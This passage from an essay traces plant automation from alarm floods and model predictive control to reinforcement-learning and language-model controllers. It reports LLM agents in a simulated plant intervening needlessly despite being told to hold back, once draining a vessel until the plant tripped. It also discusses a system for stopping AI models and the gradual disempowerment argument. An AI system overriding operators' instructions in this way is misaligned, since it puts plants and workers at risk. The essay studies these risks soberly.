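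In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive to them. *The vigilance decrement* raises a third possibility, that people stop attending to the display for a while and so report nothing at all. The remedies are better established than the cause. Norman Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Plants have often made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

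Automatic control can also hide a fault from someone who is paying attention. Suppose scale slowly builds up inside the steam-heated vessel. The controller keeps the temperature at 150 °C by opening the steam valve wider, from 60% to 70% and eventually to 90%. The temperature chart stays flat for weeks. When the valve reaches 100%, the controller cannot add more steam and the temperature begins to fall. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed the rising steam use much earlier. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system also monitor unusual movements, which here would mean an alarm on the valve's position.

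Bainbridge's last premise is that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time to check it, so he can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. But the company bought the computer because his judgment was not good enough, so it is unclear whose answer should prevail when they differ. Bainbridge called monitoring these decisions "an impossible task". She suggested making the computer use methods and a pace that an operator could follow, even if that was technically less efficient.

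She overstates the difficulty somewhat, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. An operator at Luling could not have recalculated the best gas flow every eight minutes, but he could see whether a compressor was overloaded. Her point is strongest where a wrong answer looks reasonable, such as a setpoint that is safe but wastes money.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. She argued that operators who keep their skills know they can take over, and that without those skills, monitoring is "very boring but very responsible". She does not name the plant or give the operators' reasons. The operators may simply have had bad controllers, like many of those in the later surveys. Running the process by hand also gave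 them practice they would need when the automatic system failed.

### Why alarms multiplied

If people cannot watch for rare events, a machine has to watch for them and sound an alarm. Bainbridge accepted this and suggested "alarms on alarms" if necessary, though she wondered who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working. She also warned that many flashing red lights would confuse operators.

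On an old panel, each alarm needed its own switch, wiring, lamp and labelled window in a box with limited space, so someone had to pay for it and decide that it deserved the space. In a distributed control system, the measurement is already in the computer, and an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit. Typical software offers several alarms for each measurement, such as high, very high, low, very low, changing too fast and too far from the setpoint. A plant with 200 loops and six alarms on each has 1,200 alarms before anyone considers which ones an operator needs. A safety review team that finds a possible hazard can recommend another alarm at almost no cost, but anyone who wants to remove one has to argue that nobody will ever need it. Extra alarms also seemed a reasonable substitute for the overview that operators had lost with the panel.

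Having many alarms becomes a problem during an upset, because engineers usually set the limits for steady running and one fault pushes many readings past them. If a feed pump stops, the flow after it drops, the level in the next vessel falls, the heater outlet gets too hot and the pressure drops, and each reading may set off two or three alarms. A reading that hovers around its limit can also set off the same alarm repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this with a deadband. An alarm that sounds at 80%, for instance, might not clear until the level falls below 78%.

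The operators at Three Mile Island faced a flood of alarms on a conventional panel, so software did not cause the problem. But digital systems made such floods much easier to create.

### Milford Haven, 1994

The best-known alarm flood in the process industries happened at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on Sunday, 24 July 1994. That morning an electrical storm disturbed the plant, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut that unit down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

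One tower in the cracking section separated light gases from petrol. Its outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the tower, and as the pressure rose, relief valves opened and sent the liquid towards the flare, the tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas. A drum that should have caught the liquid on the way overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded pipe meant to carry only gas. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23, more than four hours after the storm's first effects. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

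The investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. For the two operators, that was an average of one every 2.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to read each alarm, decide what it meant and act on it. They could silence the alarms, but doing so added to their work.

According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms, and the screens did not give them the overview they needed. A display showing the flows into and out of the tower side by side would probably have exposed the shut valve. As at Three Mile Island, the operators had believed an indication that a valve had moved when it had not.

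The alarm flood was one of several causes, though it gets most of the attention. The Health and Safety Executive also blamed poor maintenance, a modification to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The tower's problems had begun hours before the last eleven minutes. Fewer alarms would have helped most earlier in the day, when the operators still had time to work out why liquid was not leaving the tower.

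### How many alarms a person can handle

Five years after Milford Haven, EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, published guidelines on alarm rates. The American standard ISA-18.2 later included similar figures. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* sets out both and describes two experiments that tested them.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA's goal for normal running | Fewer than 1 |
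| ISA-18.2, steady running | 1 to 2 |
| EEMUA, normal running, probably excessive | 5 |
| ISA-18.2, limit for any ten minutes | Fewer than 10 |
| EEMUA, just after an upset, "hard to cope with" | More than 20 |
| Milford Haven, average over the last 10.7 minutes | 257 |

Plants had trouble meeting even the normal rates. A survey of 37 consoles by an industry consortium found an average of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes during normal operation, and a British government study found five. Average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 were common.

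The guidelines had little experimental support, so the Center for Operator Performance, a group of operating companies and control-system makers, commissioned Louisiana State University to test them. In the first experiment, students handled alarms on a simulated pipeline in ten-minute sessions. Their response time was the same with one, two, five or ten alarms per session. It was significantly longer with 20, but the increase was smaller when the screen grouped the alarms by priority.

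In the second experiment, working refinery operators and pipeline controllers handled alarms for an hour at a time, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 every ten minutes. About 5% of the alarms were high priority and 80% were low. The operators took an average of 19 seconds over each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At that rate an alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so they fell behind. If the 26 seconds was all working time, one person could deal with about 23 alarms every ten minutes, leaving seven. The operators kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on the rest.

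At that pace, the two operators at Milford Haven would have needed about an hour to work through their 275 alarms, even if they shared them perfectly and did nothing else.

The article concludes that the published limits are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more. That is a fair reading of the experiments, but they measured an upper limit, because the participants had no other duties. During a real upset, an operator is also adjusting valves, answering the telephone and sending people to look at equipment. Chemical Processing acknowledges this, but does not report how many operators took part. A plant that set its limit at 25 because of this research would leave its operators no time to deal with the causes of the alarms.

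Although 80% of the professionals preferred having the alarms grouped by priority, it helped them less than it had helped the students. This may be because the students had more high-priority alarms to sort. A third of their alarms were high priority, so ten alarms included three or four of these, while the professionals' 30 included only one or two.

### Texas City and training on simulators

An alarm flood at least shows the operator that something is wrong. At BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, operators were starting up a 170-foot tower, and their main level instrument showed the liquid level below ten feet and slowly falling. The actual level was about 158 feet. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report (2007) explains that the instrument measured only a few feet near the bottom of the tower. It worked by buoyancy, and once it was completely submerged, its reading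 depended only on the liquid's density, so the reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Start-up was the sort of task that Bainbridge expected designers to leave to people. It was rare and hard to specify, and operators had to do much of it by hand. The Chemical Safety Board found that the operators had no simulator to practise on. An operator who had practised might have asked why the level was falling while feed was going in and almost nothing was coming out.

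Bainbridge's first suggestion for keeping up manual skill was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they had to provide simulators. A very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of the process, as Attwood's kettle had. Teaching fast, accurate reactions required a realistic, expensive one. She wanted reliable automatic protection against failures that develop within seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, companies should not build the plant.

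Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training in general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to "provide intelligence" when the instructions ran out. An experiment by Duncan (1974), which Umbers reviews, supports her. Trainees who worked out their own method for finding faults remembered the skill better, and transferred it to new problems more successfully, than trainees who learned to follow a decision tree.

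All this costs money, and the need for it is hardest to see where automation works best. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice thinking about the process during normal work. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Plants that still run well

Most of the operators who learned on pneumatic panels have retired. Their successors never ran a plant by hand, yet most plants still operate safely from day to day. If automated plants had been depending on the older operators' skills, the trouble should have become obvious by now. Trips stop many dangerous situations before an operator has to act, and an operator who has never worked a valve by feel may not need that skill.

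The reply is right about ordinary running but less convincing about emergencies, because ordinary running tests very little of what operators know. When the professionals in the alarm experiments repeated the students' test, the two groups were about equal at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 alarms the professionals were about twice as fast. In 1962 Spencer compared operators at a liquid washing plant and found that they differed only in abnormal conditions. A company could therefore lose most of its operators' skill and see nothing unusual in its production figures until an emergency.

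Brigham and Laios (1975) came close to testing the reply directly, using a small system of leaking cans. Some subjects learned by watching an automatic controller, much as a modern operator does, and then ran the system almost as well as the best group, which had received instructions and could see the intermediate stages of the process. But their performance got worse once the system departed from the path the controller usually followed. They had learned what normal operation looked like but not how the system worked. The cans were much simpler than a refinery, but Bainbridge would have predicted the same pattern.

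It is hard to find accident records for process plants that settle whether operators' manual experience affects safety. Insurers have listed the industry's largest losses since the 1970s, but those lists measure damage in money, which rises with the size and value of plants, and they do not sort accidents by how much manual experience the operators had. A count of accidents would also miss the cases where an operator prevented one.

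Aviation has better figures, and Bainbridge took some of her examples from it. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* groups airliners by generation, and each newer, more automated generation has had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the one before. This is strong evidence against the idea that automation makes a system more dangerous overall, but weaker evidence that operators can do without manual skill. Engines, navigation and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and airline pilots still take off by hand and usually land by hand. They also have to show in a simulator, typically every six months, that they can handle emergencies, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for plants.

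## Optimizing and learning controllers

Operators also used to judge how close to its limits a plant should run. The supervisory computers of the 1960s began to take over this decision by calculating setpoints from equations. Model predictive control (MPC) took over more of it by forecasting how the plant would respond and planning several control moves ahead.

The method grew out of work at Shell in the 1970s. Two Shell engineers, Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker, presented it at a conference in 1980 as dynamic matrix control (DMC). Jacques Richalet and colleagues in France had published a similar method two years earlier. Engineers are still refining DMC, for example in *Analysis and tuning of a three-term DMC* (2023).

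A PID controller connects one reading to one valve. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), it can keep a reactor below a maximum temperature only indirectly, through careful tuning. MPC handles many readings together and includes their limits in its calculations. It rarely moves valves itself. Yokogawa (2022) explains that this kind of control sends setpoints to the PID loops below it.

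### Planning several moves and making one

To set up dynamic matrix control, engineers experiment on the running plant. They raise one setpoint slightly, record how every important reading responds over the next minutes or hours, and repeat this for each setpoint. With 10 setpoints and 20 readings, this produces 200 response curves, which form the matrix. *Constrained Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an MMA Polymerization Process* (2015), a paper about making acrylic plastic, describes two alternatives that use other kinds of model.

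At each step, often once a minute, the program forecasts the readings and looks for the moves with the lowest cost *J*:

*J* = Σ (*r* − *ŷ*ᵢ)² + *λ* Σ (Δ*u*ⱼ)²

Here *r* is the target for a reading, *ŷ*ᵢ is the forecast of that reading *i* steps ahead, and Δ*u*ⱼ is the *j*-th planned change to a setpoint in the loops below. The first sum covers the next *P* steps and the second covers the next *M* moves. In words, the program adds up the squares of all the errors it expects, and then adds a penalty for moving things around. A larger *λ* makes it gentler. It also has to stay within limits such as

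*u*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *u* ≤ *u*ₘₐₓ and *ŷ*ᵢ ≤ *y*ₘₐₓ

Take the steam-heated vessel again, at 145 °C with a target of 150. Suppose that raising the steam flow by 1% of its range has no effect after one minute, adds half a degree after two, and adds a full degree after three. To keep the arithmetic short, let the program look three minutes ahead and plan a single move, Δ*u*. If it does nothing, it expects an error of five degrees at every step, so

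*J* = 5² + (5 − 0.5Δ*u*)² + (5 − Δ*u*)² + *λ*(Δ*u*)²

With *λ* = 0.25 the cost is lowest at Δ*u* = 5, so the program raises the steam flow by 5% and predicts that the vessel will reach 150 °C in three minutes. Without the penalty it would choose 6%, which would bring the temperature closer to the setpoint sooner but overshoot it by one degree. If the steam flow were only 3% below its upper limit, the program would choose 3%.

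A minute later the vessel should still be at 145, but the thermometer reads 144. The program lowers its whole forecast by a degree and solves the problem again. This time it raises the steam by another 1%. The correction is the same whether the cause is a noisy thermometer, colder feed or a mistake in the model, because the program cannot distinguish between them.

Industrial controllers plan more than one move ahead. A program might calculate the next ten moves, but it makes only the first, discards the rest and plans again from new readings. Engineers call this a receding horizon because the end of the forecast moves forward with each step. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control of a Batch Solution Polymerization Process* (2015) lists heavy computation and a lack of systematic tuning rules as drawbacks.

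### Running closer to the limit

The formula does not account for profit, so in most industrial versions a separate calculation picks the most profitable targets that the limits allow, and the formula then steers the plant towards them. Those targets usually lie at a limit, such as the most feed the compressor can take or the lowest purity at which the product can be sold.

A plant can run closer to its limit when its readings vary less. Suppose a reading should stay below 100 and has a standard deviation of 2. If the plant keeps a margin of two standard deviations, it runs at an average of 100 − 2 × 2 = 96, and the reading exceeds 100 about 2% of the time. If better control halves the standard deviation to 1, the plant can run at 98 without exceeding the limit more often. Where the reading is proportional to output, as the load on a compressor may be, the plant makes about 2% more product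 with the same equipment. Phister had justified a $250,000 computer by a hoped-for gain of 5%, so a 2% gain from a program is worthwhile.

Evonik, a German chemical company, says that plants separating similar molecules often run with a safety margin on purity, so they use more heat than they need.

The same arithmetic determines how long a person has to respond. If a disturbance is too much for the controller and the reading climbs steadily, then

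time to the limit = margin / rate of climb

At a rise of half a unit a minute, a plant running at 96 reaches 100 in eight minutes, and a plant running at 98 reaches it in four. The loss of time is proportionally smaller if the limit that matters is a trip at 110, because the operator would have 24 minutes instead of 28.

Better control should also let fewer disturbances reach the operator. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested several kinds of control on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993 to compare methods. The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs with basic PID loops alone, but never with a standard set of additional automatic loops that adjusted the feed ratios and cut production as the pressure neared its limit. These loops were simpler than MPC but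 did some of the same work. If real plants behave similarly, an operator whose plant has an optimizer will face fewer emergencies but may have less time to respond to each.

### What the operator sets and why he switches it off

The operator no longer chooses most of the setpoints that MPC covers. He typically sets the upper and lower limits for each variable, within a wider range that engineers have fixed, and decides whether the controller runs. He can usually take back control of a single setpoint and leave the rest to the program. Engineers choose the model and the penalties, and someone in the office supplies the prices.

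An operator who distrusts the controller can leave it on but narrow the limits until it can make almost no adjustments, and the plant's records will still show it as running.

Operators have good reason to switch MPC off when the plant no longer behaves like the model. Suppose staff clean scale out of the steam-heated vessel, so that extra steam now raises the temperature twice as much. The program still increases the steam by 5%. It starts to cut back after two minutes, when the temperature is higher than the model predicted, but at three minutes the vessel is at 155 °C. An operator who had seen that happen twice might well prefer to control the steam himself.

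Sudden rain can cause the same trouble. Yokogawa writes that experienced operators at many companies have to halt automatic control and change its settings when the weather changes the temperature. It also writes that advanced control copes badly with liquids that vaporise quickly and with large changes in raw materials or changes in machinery. Yokogawa was promoting a replacement, so it had a reason to emphasise these failures. But Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, also writes that plants often leave advanced loops in manual during routine operation, or run without the analysers those loops need. He relies on studies from the 1990s.

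MPC is also harder to follow than a PID controller. It may cut the feed now because its model predicts that a vessel displayed two screens away will reach a limit in forty minutes. The operator sees production fall for no visible reason and has to decide whether the program is responding to a real problem or has made a mistake.

### Learning to run a column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa's replacement used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. It aims for the largest total of

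*w*₀ + *γw*₁ + *γ*²*w*₂ + …

where *w*₀ is the reward now, *w*₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount *γ*, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

MPC plans while the plant is running, whereas a reinforcement learning program is mostly trained beforehand. Training produces a rule that turns current readings into actions, and the program then applies that rule in the plant. Finding the rule involves many mistakes, so engineers don't train the program on a column full of flammable liquid.

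In August 2020 Yokogawa began a joint project with the Japanese company JSR's synthetic rubber business, which ENEOS Materials took over in April 2022. The rubber plant at Yokkaichi had a distillation column that separated butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two of the column's valves about every fifteen minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with both PID and advanced control.

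Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, called FKDPP. Takamitsu Matsubara, who worked on it at the institute, says it can learn a dependable rule in relatively few trials, even with many sensors and valves. Yokogawa had already tried it on a training rig of three water tanks and on a simulation of a whole chemical plant. In Yokogawa (2023), Matsubara says the key is how engineers design the reward. At Yokkaichi, engineers had to decide in advance how much steam a steadier level was worth, a judgment operators had made themselves every 15 minutes.

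The project went through much the same stages as Phister had recommended in 1959, but began with a simulator. Engineers built a model of the column and trained the program on it. They then checked the control rule it had learned against live data and old operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or did not clearly save energy, they trained it again. For six months operators reviewed its valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

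The program took over the valves on January 17, 2022. Engineers had given it fixed limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the operators could stop it at any time. It ran for 840 hours, until February 21. The operators never took manual control during that time, and all the product met the specification. At their old pace, they would have adjusted the valves more than 3,000 times.

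In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators at first called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later grew comfortable with it, and he thinks people can learn new techniques by watching it.

The staff had not worried about the trial because they could always stop the program and return to normal operation. But normal operation on this column meant adjusting two valves by hand, which the operators no longer practised.

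| | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (2022) | 35 days without manual takeover | Two valves adjusted about every 15 minutes |
| First full year | About 40% less steam | Steam previously used under manual control |
| Weather | Stable through temperature changes of about 40 °C | No figure for manual control |
| Liquid level | Within 5% of target, with an aim of 2% | No figure for manual control |
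| Length of use by 2026 | More than four years | |

All these figures come from the company that sold the system and the customer that agreed to publicise it, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 40% covers the steam the plant had used to maintain this column's level, and the comparison is with people working valves by hand. Nobody has published a test against a well-maintained MPC. The length of use is better evidence, since the plant could have gone back to manual control at any moment and had no obvious reason to keep a bad controller for four years.

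The companies' accounts differ on how well the original program lasted. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists among the benefits that the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Both may be true if the new version was an improvement and not a repair, but a start in April means that the first model did not run for most of that year.

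Controllers trained in a simulator do not always perform as well on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) tested one on a system with combined heat and power units and heat storage. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller produced energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for fixed rules. In three days on the real equipment, it cost 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for the rules. It also supplied heat less reliably, scoring 3.5 degrees on a measure where lower is better, up from 0.9 in simulation, while the rules stayed at 1.1. Three days is a very short test, but the controller lost its advantage even though the researchers had calibrated the simulator. The six months of checking by operators at Yokkaichi may have mattered as much as the algorithm.

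### Larger units and whole control rooms

By 2025 Yokogawa had moved from controlling one column to controlling a larger section of a plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several FKDPP programs were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such plants wash natural gas with an amine, a liquid that absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide, and then boil the amine with steam to reuse it. A plant that uses too little amine leaves the gas impure, but using more than it needs wastes steam.

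Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes how the companies trained the programs in a simulator, linked them to the plant's existing safety functions, and then introduced them in three phases. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power, with less manual intervention. These were early figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Even so, the programs controlled the core of that unit's process in a working gas plant.

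Honeywell has developed AI for the control room as a whole. In January 2026 the plastics maker Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept with Honeywell during live production at its complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) estimates that the technology might improve efficiency by up to 20% and cut operating costs by up to 15%. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and takes some decisions itself. In several pilots it predicted problems five to ten minutes before the alarms.

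Five minutes' warning would be valuable to an operator, particularly if an optimizer has used up part of his margin. Honeywell expects companies to use the technology to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants as veterans would. Wider responsibilities would take up some of the extra time. An inexperienced operator would also have more trouble spotting a wrong prediction, and Honeywell does not say how often the system predicted problems that never occurred.

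Evonik's system only gives advice, and operators see it on a dashboard and decide whether to follow it. Engineers at its Oxeno business simulated more than a million ways of running their plants and trained an AI model, COMPAS, to reproduce the results. COMPAS takes seconds to recommend an efficient way to run a plant from its current data, while the original simulation could take hours. Evonik reported in November 2026 that the system was in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, and that its first applications had cut steam use per ton by about 6%.

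This saving is smaller than those at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, but the plants are too different for the comparison to show that direct control saves more than advice. COMPAS shows that a company can make a useful saving and still leave the decision to the operator. But as with the operating guides of 1959, the operator bases that decision on figures he could not work out himself.

### Language models in simulated control rooms

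Reinforcement learning and MPC handle conditions that engineers have modelled. When a pump fails or a cooler loses its water, the operator has to work out what has happened and choose a response. Researchers have begun to test large language models on these tasks. Both of the main 2026 studies used simulated plants.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated plant that makes acetone, with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent trips. Language-model agents read the alarms and trends, diagnosed the fault, looked up the relevant equipment and procedures, and proposed a command such as starting a spare pump. The agents could not bypass a trip. Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios, which had one to three faults each, ended in a plant stop.

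The researchers were mainly interested in how to check a command before carrying it out. They compared five arrangements:

- no check beyond whether the plant could execute the command
- a second call to the same language model, acting as judge
- a 30-minute simulation of what the command would do
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure
- the fixed rules plus a simulation

Three of the four small models tested had five to eight stops with one of the checks in place. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check and 15 with a judge, but only seven with the fixed rules. A weak model may repeat its mistake when it reviews its own proposal. The fixed rules were independent of the model's judgment, much as a second level sensor is independent of one that has stuck.

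The fall from 18 stops to between five and eight is measured against a simulated operator who did nothing during the faults and only reset trips once the faults had ended. The simulation used for checking was also an exact copy of the plant, which no real company has. In scenarios where the plant would otherwise have tripped, the researchers removed each fault at least ten minutes after the time of that trip, so the agents often only had to keep the plant running until then. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single command they evaluated would have saved the plant.

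Alhazmi tested language models against stronger baselines. In his study, the models supervised the Tennessee Eastman plant from above the PID loops. They could change setpoints, switch on the additional automatic loops or start a prepared procedure such as a 25% production cut, but they could not operate valves directly. One baseline ran those same automatic loops from the start, and the other was a script of nine simple rules that received the same information as the models.

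| Control | Trips in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 quiet runs | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic PID loops only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| PID plus automatic loops | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Script of nine rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Language models (four versions) | 0 to 2 | 7 to 12 | 987 to 1,058 |

The models and the nine-rule script both prevented nearly all the trips. Conventional control produced more than any of the models, partly because it ran closer to the pressure limit. The models' final diagnosis of the cause of a disturbance was correct in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the script. A correct diagnosis would help an operator decide what to repair, although it evidently was not necessary for avoiding a trip.

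The models' most serious weakness was that they intervened unnecessarily. They did so in 40 of 60 quiet runs where the basic loops would have been enough, even though they had been told to hold back and given an exact forecast of the next six hours. Beginners in Bainbridge's steelworks study made a similar mistake when they cut the power too early. The interventions usually did no harm, but in one run the model GLM-5.2 made five changes in less than six hours to a plant that was correcting itself, and these gradually drained a vessel until the plant tripped. Each change had passed its safety check because the check simulated one change at a time over six hours, and the vessel took longer to empty.

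The models also depended on what engineers chose to show them. At first, their summary gave the target and measured values for the product's composition, but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the study's main model, Claude Sonnet-5, left the product 13.6 percentage points off target and took no action. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. Operators with a badly designed screen have the same problem, but they can get up and look at something else.

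Neither study included human operators, so neither can show whether the agents would do better or worse than a person. Alhazmi writes that operators still handle most abnormal situations in real plants. Plants may adopt language models sooner for engineering work than for running the process. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026), a survey, cites a project in which language models write and check PLC programs. Software would then help change the rules that controllers follow, which operators never had the power to do.

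### Levels of autonomy

Yokogawa sorts its AI products by how their output is used. Some propose setpoints to the operator, some enter the setpoints, and some move the valves. Freilich set out almost exactly the same steps in 1959, from operating guides to direct digital control.

ABB, a Swiss equipment maker, has published a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5 that resembles the one for self-driving cars. At the lower levels, the system assists a person who remains responsible. At the middle levels, it handles certain situations while a person confirms its proposals or stands by to take over. At level 5, people may be absent. A single number can mislead because it leaves out how much of the plant the system covers. The program at Yokkaichi had more authority over its two valves than any advisory system has over a refinery, but an operator still had to run the rest of the plant.

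| System | Where | What it decides | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Real plants in Marl and Antwerp | Nothing; it recommends | Choose whether to follow the advice |
| MPC | Many real plants, usually one or a few units each | Setpoints within limits | Set the limits, switch it off, handle what the model leaves out |
| FKDPP at Yokkaichi | One column in a real plant | The positions of two valves | Watch it, stop it if necessary, run everything else |
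| FKDPP at Fadhili | One unit of a real plant | Control of acid gas removal | Intervene less often than before |
| Experion Cognition | Proof of concept in a real plant | Some responses to abnormal situations | Supervise, possibly over a wider area |
| Agents of Vyas and Mercangöz and Alhazmi | Simulations only | Setpoints, and in *OperAItor* some equipment | Nobody took part |

All the real plants in the table still have operators. Some process sites run with nobody present, including small plants that separate oxygen and nitrogen from air, and some offshore wellhead platforms. Their operators work in a control room that may be hundreds of miles away, and the company sends people out for maintenance. If communications fail, nobody is on site to turn a valve by hand, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe or shut it down.

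## What the history suggests about handing decisions to AI

No company went in a single step from the man on the one-legged stool to a wellhead platform with nobody aboard. Managers and engineers got there through decades of smaller changes, most of them sensible. Some people who worry about AI think society could hand over its decisions in the same way. The plant version of their argument has four premises:

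1. Each handover has a good reason at the time, such as steadier temperatures or lower costs.
2. The override stays, at least on paper.
3. Staffing, skills and the design of the plant adapt to the automatic system.
4. Going back eventually becomes impractical, although nobody decided that it should.

The good reasons for automating plant control are easy to document. Monsanto's computer at Luling held temperatures steadier than the best operator could, and an automatic trip can shut down a process before a frightened operator has read the alarms.

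Operators could usually also override the automatic controls with hand stations, handwheels or manual mode, although manual commands on a distributed control system passed through two programs. One exception was International Paper's mill at Mansfield, which had no manual backup.

There is good evidence that plant design adapted to automatic control, since by 1951 a refinery reportedly could not return to hand control even with thousands of willing workers. The evidence that operators lost skill is weaker. Bainbridge had to infer the loss, and the best measurements of it come from pilots and doctors.

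Giving up manual control was partly a knowing choice. Mansfield's engineers knew that their mill would stop without its computers. But an engineer who left out a storage tank in the 1930s did so to save money, and had no reason to ask whether anyone could still run the refinery by hand twenty years later. Farmer noticed in 1978 that companies also rarely audited a control project after finishing it. Good operators "can adapt to almost anything", he wrote, including equipment that did not work, so the unit kept running and managers took this as proof that the project had succeeded.

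These premises show that plants came to depend on their controllers, but they don't show that this dependence was harmful. Most plants that cannot run without their controllers run well. A warning about AI also needs the premise that the system people come to depend on might stop serving them, and PID controllers give little reason to expect that.

### Three stages of dependence

Farmer also described three stages for judging how much an industry depends on a technology. In the first, people know about the technology but seldom use it. In the second, they use it widely, but losing it overnight would be at most a serious inconvenience. In the third, the industry could not exist without it. He thought process control computers had reached the second stage in the 1970s and would reach the third in the 1980s.

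The overnight test is useful because it distinguishes heavy use from dependence. An operator might consult a printed operating guide all day and still manage well without it.

| Technology | If it had disappeared overnight | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Operating guides, 1959 | Operators would have chosen setpoints without the printout | Seldom used |
| Pneumatic controllers, 1951 | Refineries would have stopped | Indispensable |
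| Distributed control systems, late 1980s | Most plants that had them would have stopped | Indispensable |
| AI that writes software, 2026 | New work would slow sharply, but existing programs would keep running | Dispensable for most companies |

Many programmers now leave much of their coding to AI, so coding has clearly passed the first stage. If every coding model vanished tonight, the programs they had written would still run, much as the controllers at Luling would have held their last setpoints. Programmers would go back to writing code themselves, which most of them learned to do before these models existed.

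Two decisions by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggest that even a leading AI developer can still do without some of its models for a while. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that stops the models in the company's research jobs if the system itself breaks down. OpenAI probably would not have designed it that way if it could not tolerate such interruptions. This is weak evidence about writing software in general, because few people were using the paused model and OpenAI had others.

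A company could reach the third stage by relying on code that nobody has read. If AI writes programs faster than the staff can study them, the company may in a few years own software that no employee understands. The software would keep running without the AI, but nobody could safely repair it. To check for this with little effort, the company could pick a piece of AI-written code at random once a year, ask a programmer to fix a fault in it without AI, and record how long the repair took. If the repairs kept taking longer, the company would be growing more dependent on AI, even if it used no more AI than before.

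The answer also depends on who loses the technology. If every company lost its coding AI at once, they would all slow down, but a company that lost it alone might go out of business. Farmer had seen this with control computers. In some industries, it was becoming "difficult to the point of impossible" to compete without them.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Competition of this kind is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

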